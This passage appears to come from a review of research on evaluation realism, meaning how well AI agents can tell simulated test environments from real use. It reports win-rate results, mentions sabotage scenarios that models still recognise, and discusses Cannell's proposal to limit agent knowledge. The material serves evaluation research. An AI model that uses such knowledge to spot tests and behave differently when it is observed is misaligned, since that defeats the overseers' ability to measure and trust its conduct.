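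| What the researchers changed | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code (Kissane and colleagues) | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| A real session as the opening (Lim and Neo) | 29% | 42% |
| Real records for the tool simulator (Williams and colleagues) | 11.6% | 49.5% |
| Repeated redrafting, tested on Sonnet 4.6 (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | 10% | 26% |
| Repeated redrafting, tested on Opus 4.8 (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | 2% | 7% |

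The rows shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the judges and the real transcripts differed. Lim and Neo's 42% is better than it looks, since the real sessions they started from scored only 43% against other real sessions. But the judge saw each real opening together with its continuation, so much of what it rated was real. Three exchanges also leave little time for contradictions to build up.

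Realistic details don't help much if the situation itself is suspicious. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a tool helped the auditor write more natural messages in tests for flattery. The win rate for the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate for whole transcripts didn't improve. The judge still noticed the harmful subject matter and a story that developed too neatly.

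Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by the environment from awareness caused by the task. They imitated the coding tool Claude Code so closely that on ordinary tasks the best model could identify the test only 62% of the time. The same models still recognised the sabotage scenarios. Evaluators may be unable to avoid this, because a chance to sabotage safety research is unusual wherever it occurs. Souly and colleagues point out that this recognition needn't distort the results if the agent would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, that is, if $b_E = b_T$.

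Newer models may also notice flaws that older ones missed. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 ordinary coding tasks, their best single method still had a win rate below 20% with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different set-ups, but evaluators can't assume that an environment realistic enough for last year's models is realistic enough for this year's.

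Greater realism can also weaken the test. The redrafting drew the auditor away from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. There, a score for keeping to the original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. An audit could look completely natural because it had become an ordinary conversation that gave the agent no opportunity to misbehave.

### An agent that knows less

An agent can recognise a simulation only if it has some idea of what reality is like. Jake Cannell therefore proposes limiting what the agent knows, rather than making the simulation more convincing, in his forum post *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, which *Blog post review* (2022) discusses. An agent that had spent its whole existence, including its training, in a world with medieval technology would never have heard of computers. It wouldn't find the absence of electricity suspicious, so the world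 could be fairly simple and still seem complete.

The proposal is sound as a point about realism, but evaluators can't apply it to current language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about computers, simulations and tests of AI. It also can't measure hacking skill, since an agent that has never heard of a computer can't attack one. It might help show how an agent treats others once it has power over them, if its conduct in a medieval village predicts its conduct in a modern company. That is a much larger inference than one from a mock company to a real one. The isolation would also have to be nearly perfect, because a single book about simulations could lead the agent to suspect it is in one.

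Any evaluator can at least invent a company instead of copying a famous one, and keep its files out of developers' training data. The agent then can't compare the company with a real original, and it won't have seen the test in training.
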